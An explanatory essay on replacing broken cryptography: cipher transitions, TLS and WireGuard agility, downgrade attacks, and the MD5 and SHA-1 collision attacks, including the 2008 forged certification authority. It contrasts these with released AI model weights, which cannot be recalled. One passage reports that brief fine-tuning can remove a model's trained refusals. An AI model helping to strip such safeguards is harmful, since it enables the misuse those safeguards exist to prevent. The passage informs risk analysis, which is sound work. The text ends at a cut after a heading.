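# Replacing broken cryptography, and why released AI model weights cannot be replaced

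## Background: how ciphers earn trust and what releasing weights means

Cryptography protects information with mathematical procedures, and their designers expect some to fail. When an algorithm breaks, its users can switch to another. A developer who publishes an AI model for download has no comparable remedy, because anyone who downloaded it still has a working copy, whatever flaws the developer later finds.

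Replacing a cipher is slow and expensive, but it does happen. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), introduced in 1977, used 56-bit keys, short enough that attackers could eventually hope to try every one. Triple DES followed as a stopgap in 1999, and a stronger design, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in 2001. The US standards agency NIST disallowed Triple DES in 2024. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the transition from Triple DES to AES at 23 years. It uses the term cryptographic agility for the ability to replace the algorithms in a system while keeping it secure and running.

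### Algorithms, keys and Kerckhoffs's principle

An encryption algorithm is a recipe for scrambling a message, the same for everyone who uses it. A key is a string of bits, ideally random, that the algorithm combines with the message, and each pair of correspondents has their own. Someone whose key leaks can generate a new one in a fraction of a second. When the algorithm fails, everyone who runs it needs new software and sometimes new hardware, and they have to coordinate the change or they can no longer read each other's messages.

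The rule that only a cipher's key should need to be secret dates to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant keeping the material part of the system secret, such as its codebooks, tables and machines. He argued that if too many people hold a secret system, any engagement in which one of them takes part can expose it. The third requirement was that correspondents must be able to change the key at will.

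Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version: a system's security must depend on the choice of its keys, and designers should assume everything else is public. He also concludes more generally from the second and third requirements that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Kerckhoffs himself was less optimistic about replacing them. He thought the freedom to change keys was essential, but also a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on through a long campaign.

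Encryption, which makes a message unreadable to anyone without the right key, is only one of the tools this principle governs. In symmetric encryption, which includes AES, both sides hold the same key; in public-key cryptography, each person has a public key and a private key. A digital signature uses such a pair to show who signed a document and that nobody has altered it since. The signer computes the signature with the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. A hash function needs no key and condenses an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. A good one makes it infeasible to find an input that yields a given output, or two different inputs that yield the same output, called a collision. Signature schemes usually sign a document's hash instead of the document, so a weak hash function can undermine a sound signature algorithm.

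### How a published algorithm earns confidence

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers can safely publish how a cipher works. Modern cryptographers go further and use publication to test it. Designers release a full specification, other people spend years attacking it, and the attackers publish even partial successes. NIST has run open competitions this way since the one that produced AES, and attackers do break some entrants. Researchers completely broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum cryptography (algorithms that run on ordinary computers but are designed to withstand attacks by quantum ones), in about an hour on a laptop.

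A more recent case is HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in another NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher at the AI company, working with its model Claude Mythos Preview, improved on the best known attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything, which makes this the least disruptive stage for a design to fail. The attack also shows that two years without a break is fairly weak evidence of security.

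AES has a much longer record. AES-128, the version with 128-bit keys, applies the same scrambling step ten times, and cryptanalysts measure their progress by how many of these rounds they can defeat. The same Anthropic project made the best attacks on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because it needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. It also does not work on the ten-round cipher that people actually use, whose three extra rounds are a safety margin. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) suggests that the speed-up may matter less than the model's failure to find a stronger attack on seven rounds, let alone on the full cipher. Aumasson, a cryptographer, attributes his trust in symmetric designs partly to thousands of hours of such attempts, most of which failed and so were never published.

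Public-key schemes often have further support from a reduction, which is a proof that any fast method for breaking the scheme could be turned into a fast method for solving some well-studied mathematical problem. One such problem is finding a very short step between points of a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. If nobody can solve the problem quickly, nobody can break the scheme quickly either. The belief that the problem takes too much computation to solve is called the hardness assumption, and it is unproved but publicly tested. A reduction therefore doesn't remove doubt about the scheme's security, but it moves that doubt from a new scheme, which few people have studied, to an older problem that many have.

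Reductions cover less than the phrase "provably secure" tends to imply. Aumasson mentions VSH, a hash function with a proof of collision resistance, for which it was still possible to find inputs matching a given output. The proofs can also be wrong. When he had language models check security proofs from the 2026 EUROCRYPT conference, they found problems in most of them, though a faulty proof need not mean an insecure scheme. Symmetric ciphers generally have no reduction, because their designers deliberately remove the mathematical structure that one would need. Removing that structure also has an advantage, since attackers can use it too. A large quantum computer would break the main public-key algorithms in use today, RSA and those built on elliptic curves, but Valsorda explains in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* that it would not endanger AES at its present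 key sizes.

### Security levels, and what nobody has proved

Cryptographers express an algorithm's strength as a security level, which is the number of operations the best known attack needs, written as a power of two. At 128 bits, an attack takes about 2^128 operations. The security level can differ from the key length. The two are the same for AES-128 because no known attack is meaningfully better than trying every key. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, and known factoring methods are far faster than trying every possibility, so RSA needs a 3,072-bit number to reach the same level, according to estimates in NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025).

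Hash functions offer at most half their output length in security against collisions, for a different reason. Among k outputs there are roughly k²/2 pairs, and each pair of n-bit outputs matches with probability 1 in 2^n. A collision therefore becomes likely once k reaches about 2^(n/2), so a 256-bit hash function offers at most 128 bits of security against collisions.

Bitcoin mining, which evaluates a hash function over and over, is the largest computation of this kind in the world. *Exahash, Zettahash, Yottahash* (Cook, 2026) put its rate in February 2026 at 1.136 × 10^21 hashes per second. Mining machines cannot test AES keys, but if they could test one key per hash, trying all 2^128 keys (about 3.4 × 10^38) would take 3.0 × 10^17 seconds, or about 9.5 billion years. Finding the key would take half that time on average.

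| Security level | Time for a full search at that rate |
|---|---|
| 56 bits (DES) | under a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 80 bits | about 18 minutes |
| 112 bits | about 145,000 years |
| 128 bits (AES-128) | about 9.5 billion years |

Each added bit doubles the work of an exhaustive search, so a defender can keep ahead of faster hardware by adding a few bits. But the table holds only while exhaustive search remains the best attack, and a better one can suddenly remove many bits of security. Aumasson reads the HAWK result as lowering the medium-sized version from its 128-bit target to at most 108 bits. Barker and Barker add that progress on factoring and related problems, together with the prospect of quantum computers, has made it doubtful that one number can describe such different algorithms. For post-quantum algorithms, NIST instead uses five broad categories, each defined by comparison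 with an attack on AES or a standard hash function.

Almost all cryptography in everyday use depends on the unproven assumption that it is hard to break. Nobody has shown that breaking AES must take 2^128 operations, or that factoring must be slow. A proof would have to rule out every possible method of attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. There are exceptions that don't depend on such an assumption, such as the one-time pad, but its random key must be as long as the message and must never be reused.

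Mathematicians have recently come somewhat closer to proofs of this type. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a conjecture from the 1970s, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in an n × n table of numbers. Its formula is the same as that of the determinant from school algebra, which is easy to compute, but without the minus signs. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that any calculation that builds the permanent from additions and multiplications needs at least about 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c. A polynomial such as n^k equals 2^(k·log n), so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, though it stays far below an exponential like 2^n.

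This changes little for cryptography, because the bound applies to arithmetic on whole numbers or similar quantities, while an attacker's computer can manipulate individual bits in any way. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the result as a long-standing "warmup" for P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that a cipher is secure, since it would guarantee only that some instances of a problem are hard, and a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

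### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the program works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next piece, comparing its prediction with the real continuation, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Whatever the model can do afterwards depends on those weights, and anyone who has the file containing them and sufficient hardware can run the model.

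Most people use AI models by sending requests to a company's servers, and never hold the model file. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI prefer this term to the looser "open source" because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and pipeline (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

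Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. It accounts for much of the value of open weights. A hospital can adapt a model to medical records that must not leave the building, and speakers of a language that commercial developers neglect can improve a model's performance in it. The largest models still require substantial computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

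Developers also train models not to help with certain kinds of harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes safeguards around a model from safeguards inside it. A content filter that screens requests and replies is a separate program, so a person who runs the model on their own machine can leave it off. A trained tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's skills, so nobody can detach it like a filter, but further training can overwrite it. The institute's researchers report that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuning methods for suppressing harmful capabilities. Users sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on common, harmless datasets. Researchers call the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate modification by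 someone who holds the weights its tamper resistance.

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should be secure even if the enemy knows the whole algorithm, as long as the key stays secret. A developer who releases weights keeps nothing secret that corresponds to a key. The model's safeguards therefore have to work against people who have every part of them and can change any part.

### Why release runs one way

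A developer can host a model and publish its weights later, but cannot take the weights back once they are published. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without contacting the developer and can pass on exact copies. Removing the official download does not remove existing copies. The UK AI Security Institute still sees some use in removing it, because this slows further spread, and suggests that a developer can also make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

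The operator of a hosted model, by contrast, can change its safeguards for every user at once.

With open weights, a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. A broken cipher normally exposes its own users, so they have a reason to switch, even if they do so slowly. Many honest users of a faulty model will update too. But someone who wants the model for the very uses the safeguard was meant to prevent has good reason to keep the old copy, and once one such person has removed the safeguard and posted the result, nobody else needs to repeat the work.

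## TLS and WireGuard: building systems whose algorithms can be replaced

Switching to a new cipher is practical only in a system designed to allow it. Two widely used protocols allow it in opposite ways. Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects the connection between a browser and a website, lets the two choose from lists of algorithms each time they connect. WireGuard, which creates private tunnels between computers, uses one fixed set of algorithms, so everyone must move to a new version of the protocol to change any of them.

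### The parts of an agile system

Barker and colleagues apply the term cryptographic agility to protocols, software, hardware and whole organisations, with a slightly different meaning for each. For a communication protocol, it means that the two ends can still communicate while new algorithms are introduced, and that they stop using the vulnerable ones, which has proved much harder.

A simple way to make an algorithm replaceable is to include an identifier in the message, a number that specifies which algorithm the sender used. Without one, the receiver has to infer the algorithm from the protocol's version number, and a new version usually takes a standards body considerable effort. Identifiers also make negotiation possible, since each end can send the other the identifiers of the algorithms it supports.

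Programs gain agility mostly by keeping their cryptography separate from the rest of their code. An email application that contains its own encryption code needs rewriting when the algorithm changes, while one that calls a shared library through a general interface may need only a new library. An administrator can also set a policy for the library that switches off an algorithm without changing the applications. The policy might block the library from encrypting anything new with Triple DES but still let it decrypt old files and emails.

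None of this helps an organisation replace cryptography it has forgotten it uses. Barker and colleagues therefore recommend making an inventory of the algorithms and key lengths used in software, devices and certificates, and first replacing those that protect the most important data.

### How a TLS connection settles on its algorithms

Before a browser and a server can encrypt anything, they have to agree on algorithms and a shared key, and the browser has to check that it has reached the right server. They do this in an opening exchange called the handshake. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, by Rescorla, describes the current version of TLS, which dates from 2018. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet standards, reissued it with small changes in July 2026. The handshake usually goes as follows, with the browser as the "client".

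1. The client sends a random number, the protocol versions it supports, and separate lists of the symmetric ciphers, key-exchange methods and signature algorithms it will accept. It normally adds its half of a key exchange for one or more of those methods, guessing that the server will support one of them.
2. The server picks one item from each list. It replies with a random number of its own, the chosen cipher and its half of the chosen key exchange. If the client guessed wrong, the server asks it to try again with another method from the list. If the two have nothing in common, the server must end the connection.
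3. Each side combines the other's half with a secret that it has kept to itself, and both arrive at the same key. The classic method for this is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which relies on the assumption that an eavesdropper who sees both halves can't feasibly compute the result. The 2026 text describes this step more generally, so that post-quantum methods fit into it too. Both sides encrypt everything from here on.
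4. The server sends its certificate, in which a certification authority vouches for the server's public key. It then signs the entire handshake so far with the matching private key, and adds a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the shared key can compute.
5. The client checks the certificate, the signature and the tag, and sends a tag of its own. The two can now exchange web pages.

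A server must skip any cipher on the client's list that it doesn't recognise and carry on with the rest. Because of this rule, a browser maker can add a new algorithm without breaking anything, even before any server supports it.

Version numbers were supposed to work similarly. A server that received a newer version number than it knew should have answered with an older one, but many servers rejected the connection instead. To work around this, the designers of TLS 1.3 had clients permanently write the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field and list the versions they actually support elsewhere in the message. Engineers can build in a mechanism for change and find years later that it doesn't work because hardly anyone has used it.

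### Retiring an algorithm

To retire an algorithm, a server operator deletes it from the server's configuration, or a browser maker ships a release that no longer offers it. Both changes are technically trivial. But clients that support only the old algorithm can no longer connect to the operator's server, and the new browser can't reach servers that haven't added a newer one.

*Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015) reports that software makers hesitate to remove weak algorithms, and administrators hesitate to disable them, for fear of cutting somebody off. Each side therefore tends to wait for the other, and people keep using seriously flawed algorithms long after experts have told them to stop. Housley thinks ending this often takes social pressure. The stream cipher RC4, for example, stayed in web browsers until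 the engineer Andrei Popov led an effort to remove it, and the IETF prohibited it in TLS in 2015. Browser makers have also started warning visitors when a site uses an outdated algorithm, which gives the site's customers a reason to complain.

Certificates make algorithms even slower to replace. A certification authority's own certificate often has to last for decades, and browsers can't drop the signature algorithm it uses without rejecting every certificate that depends on it.

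Housley's guidelines, which the IETF adopted as RFC 7696, are mostly meant to make algorithms easier to replace. (He later co-wrote the NIST white paper, so the large overlap between the two isn't independent agreement.) A protocol must identify its algorithms and name at least one strong algorithm that every implementation supports, so that any two can always connect. Its designers should keep the required set small and list it in a separate document, so they can revise it without reopening the whole protocol. They should also warn implementers of expected changes, for example by labelling an algorithm "MUST−", which means that it is required now but they expect to downgrade it. Developers should measure which algorithms people actually use and remove the rest, because bugs in rarely used code can go unnoticed for years.

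An identifier should stay in the public registry after its algorithm falls out of favour, but Housley wanted a way to mark such identifiers. The IETF (2025) has since added a "D", for "discouraged", to several TLS registries.

### Downgrade attacks

The first message of a handshake is unencrypted because the two ends don't share a key yet. Someone who controls part of the network between them can alter the message. In a downgrade attack, they replace the strong options on the client's list of algorithms with a weak one, and the server picks it even if both ends support strong algorithms.

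Researchers published two attacks of this kind in 2015, FREAK and Logjam. Both exploited deliberately weak "export" options with 512-bit keys, which software makers had included in products for foreign customers in the 1990s because of US export rules. Many servers still accepted these options long after the rules had changed.

In FREAK, the attacker changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade RSA, and the server replied with a 512-bit RSA key. The browser hadn't requested one and should have rejected it, but several major TLS implementations had a bug that made them accept it. An attacker could factor a key of that size in hours on rented computers. Because many servers reused the same key for a long time, factoring it once let the attacker target many connections.

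Logjam did much the same to Diffie–Hellman without needing a bug in the browser. In TLS 1.2 the server signed the numbers it sent for the key exchange, but not the name of the option it had chosen. The browser therefore accepted a validly signed 512-bit export exchange as an ordinary one with small numbers.

Each handshake still ended with an authentication tag covering all the messages, which should have exposed the tampering. But the two ends computed the tag from the secret they had just exchanged, and the attacker, who now knew that secret, could forge the tag. The security of the negotiation therefore depended on the weak algorithm it had selected. To avoid this problem, Barker and colleagues advise that whatever protects a negotiation should be at least as strong as the algorithms it might select.

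The designers of TLS 1.3 responded partly by removing options, including every symmetric cipher they considered outdated and static RSA key exchange, in which the client encrypts a secret with the server's long-term public key. They also stopped servers from choosing their own Diffie–Hellman parameters. A client now lists the standard parameter sets it accepts, so a server can't give it parameters that are too small.

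The server's signature now covers the whole handshake, including the client's list as the server received it, so a browser can tell if somebody edited the list on the way. To hide the edit, an attacker would have to forge a signature under the server's long-term key, and breaking a weak key exchange doesn't help with that.

An attacker might instead try to push both ends back to TLS 1.2, where these protections don't apply. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to use 1.2, it must end its random number with eight fixed bytes, the first seven of which spell DOWNGRD. A client that supports 1.3 will break off the connection if it sees them. The attacker can't erase these bytes, because the TLS 1.2 signature covers the random numbers. Rescorla acknowledges that this defense doesn't work with static RSA key exchange, where the server makes no such signature.

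Static RSA remained an option in TLS 1.2 for years afterwards. In July 2026, eleven years after FREAK and Logjam, Aviram's IETF standard *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* retired it, along with the original form of Diffie–Hellman, which doesn't use elliptic curves. Operators of older servers still have to apply the change.

### WireGuard's single set of algorithms

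Donenfeld (2017), in *WireGuard*, argues that the continuing vulnerabilities in TLS show how much complexity a choice of ciphers adds, so he deliberately left that choice out of WireGuard. All WireGuard users exchange keys with the elliptic curve Curve25519, encrypt with the cipher ChaCha20, and hash with BLAKE2s. If one of these turns out to be flawed, every endpoint will have to update.

The main benefit is that there is no list of ciphers for an attacker to tamper with or an administrator to misconfigure. Donenfeld's Linux version is also small enough for a reviewer to read in full, at fewer than 4,000 lines of code. He contrasts this with OpenVPN, an older tunnel that brings in all of TLS, and with IPsec, whose layered design he considers correct in theory but very hard to implement safely.

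When Donenfeld proposed adding WireGuard to the Linux kernel in 2018, the kernel developer James Bottomley objected that its algorithms would certainly need replacing one day. He argued that if WireGuard had succeeded by then, its maintainers would have to either release an incompatible version, which would break connections everywhere, or hurriedly add support for several versions, which would introduce bugs. Bottomley wanted WireGuard to be able to handle two protocol versions from the start, but he didn't ask for a full choice of ciphers.

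Donenfeld (2018) replied that the protocol already allowed for this. Every WireGuard message starts with a field that gives its type, so a new version can use new types and run alongside the old one. The format also has three more reserved fields. Both endpoints begin their calculations by hashing a version label and a list of the algorithms. If they disagree about either, they get different results and can't complete a handshake.

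This is a good answer on the format, but running two versions side by side brings back some of what WireGuard left out, because while an endpoint accepts both, something has to decide which one each connection uses. Unless an administrator settles that in advance, an attacker who blocks the new version's messages might be able to force a connection onto the old one. Wouters (2018) also complained on a cryptography mailing list that, with a five-year upgrade cycle, people will be managing two versions after five years and three after ten.

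WireGuard will probably have to replace Curve25519 first, because a large quantum computer would break it. As a hedge, Donenfeld included an optional mode in which endpoints also share a symmetric key in advance.

Housley had warned against tying a protocol to "one true" set of algorithms, citing Wi-Fi as his example. The first Wi-Fi standard offered a single encryption method, WEP, and the standard's designers shaped many other details of the protocol around WEP. When researchers found that WEP was quite weak, specifying and deploying alternatives took a very large effort. Housley still grants that a single set makes a protocol simpler and spares administrators decisions they may get wrong. At a minimum, he asks that a protocol have a version number, which WireGuard does.

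The better choice seems to depend on who controls the two ends of the connection. WireGuard users exchange public keys before they first connect, so both ends often belong to one organisation, or at least to people who can agree on a date to change algorithms. A browser has to reach millions of servers run by strangers, and no date would suit them all, so TLS needs some way for old and new algorithms to coexist, which makes it more complex.

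The ability to swap algorithms also matters less than the argument between the two camps suggests. According to Housley, in most cases the algorithm stays strong and attackers exploit the way a protocol uses it. A new cipher may not fix such a flaw, and engineers may have to change the protocol itself, which is how WireGuard handles every change. Having a choice can even lead people to choose badly. When the BEAST attack exposed a flaw in how TLS used its ciphers, many sites switched off modern algorithms and went back to clearly weaker ones.

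### Updates, and devices that cannot take them

Under either design, new code has to reach the machines that run the old code, and some machines can't receive it. Housley notes that many tiny devices have no way to update their built-in software, and that others are in places where an update is very inconvenient. Medical and safety equipment may need new certification before an update, and industrial control systems often have upgrade cycles of many years. A function built into a chip's circuits can't be changed, so a new algorithm may require a new chip. A phone's removable SIM card is easy to replace, but manufacturers deliberately make the security chip in a laptop difficult to replace.

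Fixed code can also be a security feature. When a computer starts, its boot code checks a digital signature on the software it is about to load, so that an attacker can't substitute something else. An attacker who could rewrite the boot code could remove this check, so manufacturers make the code impossible to rewrite. But then they can't repair it if the signature algorithm fails. Barker and colleagues advise choosing the most conservative algorithm available and estimating how much security the device will need over its lifetime. For older equipment, an organisation can sometimes put a separate device in front to handle the encryption. Otherwise it has to buy new equipment, which is expensive but removes the flaw.

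An update channel is useful only if there is a replacement algorithm to send through it. According to Housley, the hash function SHA-256, which replaced SHA-1, took more than five years to go from specification to widespread use, so waiting for a break before looking for a successor leaves a long period without a secure replacement. Ideally, he writes, a protocol would require two independent sets of algorithms, so that the second is already widely deployed if the first fails. The two sets need to differ enough that one mathematical advance doesn't defeat both, and people have to use the second set regularly or its bugs will go unnoticed. Algorithms rarely fail without warning, and most, like DES, weaken slowly enough to leave time for a successor.

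Finally, the owners of the endpoints have to accept the change. Many are indifferent, but a connection takes two parties, so those who want the change have some leverage over the rest. Once the major browsers stop offering an algorithm, a site that supports nothing else loses its visitors, so even an indifferent operator has to upgrade. Nobody has that leverage over a person running a downloaded AI model, because the model can run without connecting to anyone else.

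## MD5 and SHA-1: retiring two broken hash functions

For about two decades, most software that needed a hash function used MD5 or SHA-1. Ronald Rivest announced MD5 in 1991, and NIST published SHA-1 in 1995. Researchers have since broken both by finding ways to produce collisions far faster than the designers intended. Standard libraries still include both functions. Anyone can download a program that finds MD5 collisions, but it no longer helps them impersonate a bank's website.

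### Why a collision matters for signatures

A digital signature covers a document's hash, so it is also valid for any other document with the same hash. Suppose a fraudster writes two contracts with the same hash, one that a customer is willing to sign and one that she would refuse. She signs the first, and the fraudster copies her signature onto the second. Anyone who checks the signature will conclude that she signed the second contract, although her private key never leaked and the signature algorithm worked correctly.

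The fraudster needs some control over both documents. It is much harder to find a document with the same hash as one that someone else has already written and signed. Cryptographers call this a second preimage, and nobody has published a practical way to find one for MD5 or SHA-1. Both functions are therefore broken for some purposes but still usable for others, which is one reason they have taken so long to retire.

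### The birthday bound

Every hash function has collisions because there are more possible inputs than outputs. The earlier estimate, based on counting pairs of outputs, was that finding a collision in an n-bit function takes roughly 2^(n/2) trials, and a more exact calculation gives nearly the same figure.

Suppose the function has N = 2^n possible outputs and behaves like a random draw, and the attacker hashes k different inputs. The second output misses the first with probability 1 − 1/N. The third misses both earlier ones with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. The probability that all k outputs differ is the product

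(1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − (k − 1)/N).

For small x, 1 − x is very close to e^(−x), so the product is roughly e^(−k²/2N). The product falls to one half when k²/2N equals ln 2, which gives k ≈ 1.18 × √N, or 1.18 × 2^(n/2). With N = 365, k is about 23, so in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Cryptographers call 2^(n/2) the birthday bound.

MD5 has 128-bit outputs, so finding a collision should take about 2^64 trials, or 1.8 × 10^19. For SHA-1, which has 160-bit outputs, it should take about 2^80, or 1.2 × 10^24. Finding a second preimage should take about 2^128 trials for MD5 and 2^160 for SHA-1, because only a match with one particular output counts.

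These are the amounts of work needed to attack a function with no flaws, and an attack that needs less counts as a break. SHA-1's output would be too short today even if the function had no flaws, since the world's Bitcoin miners can easily compute 2^80 hashes.

### Ordinary and chosen-prefix collisions

MD5 splits its input into 512-bit blocks and mixes each one in turn into a running 128-bit state. The state after the last block is the hash. If two inputs of equal length reach the same state after the same number of blocks and are identical from there on, they have the same hash.

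Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu exploited this in 2004, when they presented the first MD5 collision. From any starting state, their method finds two different pairs of blocks that lead to the same new state. An attacker can therefore take any beginning P and any ending S, and compute two different middles, C and C′, such that

MD5(P, C, S) = MD5(P, C′, S).

In an ordinary collision, the two files have the same beginning, and the attacker has little control over the only parts that differ, C and C′, which look like random data. This can still be dangerous because many file formats let a few bytes control what is displayed. A forger can put both versions of a contract into both files and use the differing bytes to select which one appears on the screen.

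*MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) describes how researchers built the first pair of colliding certificates in 2005 by hiding the differing blocks in the public keys, which look random anyway. The owner's name comes before the key in a certificate, so it fell within the beginning that both certificates had to share. A forger had little to gain from two certificates that named the same owner.

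Marc Stevens removed this restriction in his master's thesis in 2007. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings, P and P′, and then computes middles that make the hashes agree:

MD5(P, C, S) = MD5(P′, C′, S).

Two files with different beginnings leave MD5 in unrelated states. The attacker first searches for a short string to add to each file so that the difference between the states has a particular form. This birthday search takes less computation than one for a full collision, because the states need to agree only in part. The attacker then adds a few more blocks that cancel the remaining difference piece by piece. The whole process takes far more computation than an ordinary collision, but it can produce two certificates with different names and the same hash.

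### The forged certification authority of 2008

By mid-2008, MD5 collisions had been public for four years. To find out which certification authorities still signed with MD5, Sotirov and colleagues, a group of seven that included Stevens, collected more than 100,000 website certificates. About 30,000 of these came from authorities that Firefox trusted. Of those, about 9,000 had MD5 signatures, and the RapidSSL brand had issued 97% of the 9,000. Six authorities had used MD5 that year.

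The group planned to prepare two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one for an ordinary website and one stating that its holder was a certification authority. They would then order the first from RapidSSL, whose signature on it would also be valid on the second.

But an authority fills in part of each certificate itself, including a serial number and the start and end of its validity. The group had to predict these details about three days ahead, before computing the collision. They were fairly predictable at RapidSSL, which issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the order and numbered its certificates consecutively. The group estimated how high the serial numbers would get over a weekend, then bought certificates on Sunday evening to bring the count to the number it needed. It failed on three weekends because of bad timing or other customers' orders, and succeeded on the fourth.

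The computation took about a day for each attempt, mostly on a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. It needed roughly 2^51 operations, about 8,000 times fewer than the birthday bound. The group spent $657 on certificates.

The group could have used the forged authority to issue a certificate for any website, and every common browser would have accepted it. Sites that had bought certificates with a better hash function were just as exposed, because their visitors' browsers also trusted RapidSSL. To prevent misuse, the group had dated the forgery to August 2004 so that browsers would treat it as expired. A malicious forgery would have been hard to block, because browsers looked in each certificate for the address where they could check whether it was still valid, and the forged certificate had no room for that address.

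VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates as soon as the group announced the result on 30 December 2008, and promised to stop using it for all its website certificates by the end of January 2009. Another of the six, TC TrustCenter, replied that the attack didn't apply to it, partly because it chose serial numbers at random, and an attacker has to predict the serial number to prepare the collision. Sotirov and colleagues recommended random serial numbers only as a stopgap and told certificate authorities to replace MD5.

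The group withheld the details of their improved method until March 2009 and published working code that June. The major authorities had stopped using MD5 almost half a year earlier, and the group thought the code was safe to release. A collision can be used to forge a certificate only if an authority will sign one of the two versions.

The certificates that authorities had already signed with MD5 remained a problem. An ordinary certificate was safe for the site that had bought it, but a browser couldn't reliably tell it from one half of a forged pair. Forgers could also give their certificates any date they liked, so rejecting only the recent ones wouldn't have helped much. Sotirov and colleagues saw a case for revoking every MD5 certificate, but also a case for leaving them alone, since an earlier forgery was unlikely and replacing thousands of certificates would be expensive.

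### Flame, and the certificates Microsoft overlooked

Others besides the public certification authorities also signed with MD5. In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, espionage software found mainly on computers in the Middle East. It was at least two years old by then, according to Schneier on Security's *Flame* (2012). Its creators had signed part of it so that Windows would accept it as a Microsoft update.

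They did so with certificates from Microsoft's Terminal Server Licensing Service, which companies used to license remote access to Windows. Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2718704* (2012) explains that on Windows Vista and later, an attacker needed both access to these certificates and an MD5 collision. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft also warned that attackers could sign code without a collision, presumably on older versions of Windows. To pass off the signed code as an update, attackers also had to control part of the network between the victim and Microsoft.

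Stevens, by then at the Dutch research institute CWI, expected to find his own published method in Flame, but he found a new kind of chosen-prefix collision. According to CWI, he thought it must have taken world-class cryptanalysis. Flame's developers had evidently worked it out themselves, so keeping the 2009 code secret would probably not have stopped them.

Microsoft was still using MD5 here eight years after the first collision because nobody at the company had removed it. In an interview with Silicon UK (*Microsoft ‘Oversight’ Helped Flame Spread*), Ronald Cramer, who led the cryptology group at CWI, called this an "important oversight", given what researchers had published in 2009. The mistake is understandable, because a certificate for managing licences doesn't sound critical to security, but Windows traced it back to the same Microsoft authority that it trusted for code. The kind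 of inventory that Barker and colleagues recommend might have found the remaining use of MD5.

Microsoft first invalidated the certificates, then waited for that fix to reach most users before strengthening the update system itself. Flame's developers could still produce MD5 collisions, but an up-to-date copy of Windows would no longer accept the certificates they had used.

### Twelve years of warning about SHA-1

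In 2005 Wang and Yu, together with Yiqun Lisa Yin, announced a collision attack on SHA-1. They estimated that it would take 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times fewer than the birthday bound of 2^80. This was still more computation than they could carry out, so they did not produce a collision.

Others lowered the estimates but had trouble finding a collision. In 2007 a group in Graz, Austria, estimated that it would take fewer than 2^61 hash computations. They asked volunteers to lend their computers to the search, but after a year and a half had covered less than a tenth of the possibilities, Sotirov and colleagues report. In 2015 Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin found a collision for SHA-1, but only by choosing its starting state as well as the input. Karpman (2017), in *Recent advances on SHA-1 collision attacks*, estimates that this takes about 2^57.5 hash computations, or under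 two weeks on 64 graphics processors. The real SHA-1 always begins from the same state, so this attack couldn't forge a signature.

The first real SHA-1 collision came in February 2017, in an attack the researchers named SHAttered. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presents two PDF files with different contents and the same hash. The attack took about 2^63 computations. On the project's website, Stevens, Karpman and colleagues equate this to a year's work for 110 graphics processors, whereas a plain birthday search would need 12 million. They also note that by then a smartphone could find an MD5 collision in 30 seconds. The researchers estimated the cost of renting the computers at $110,000, as reported in TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*, a university course page.

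SHAttered was an ordinary collision, and forging a certification authority like the one of 2008 would take a chosen-prefix collision. Gaëtan Leurent and Peyrin computed the first one for SHA-1 in 2019 and described it in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, published in January 2020. The computation took two months on 900 graphics processors, and they estimated that an attacker renting cheap ones could repeat it for about $45,000. Within three years of SHAttered, attackers could carry out a considerably more useful attack for less than half the price.

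### When each party stopped

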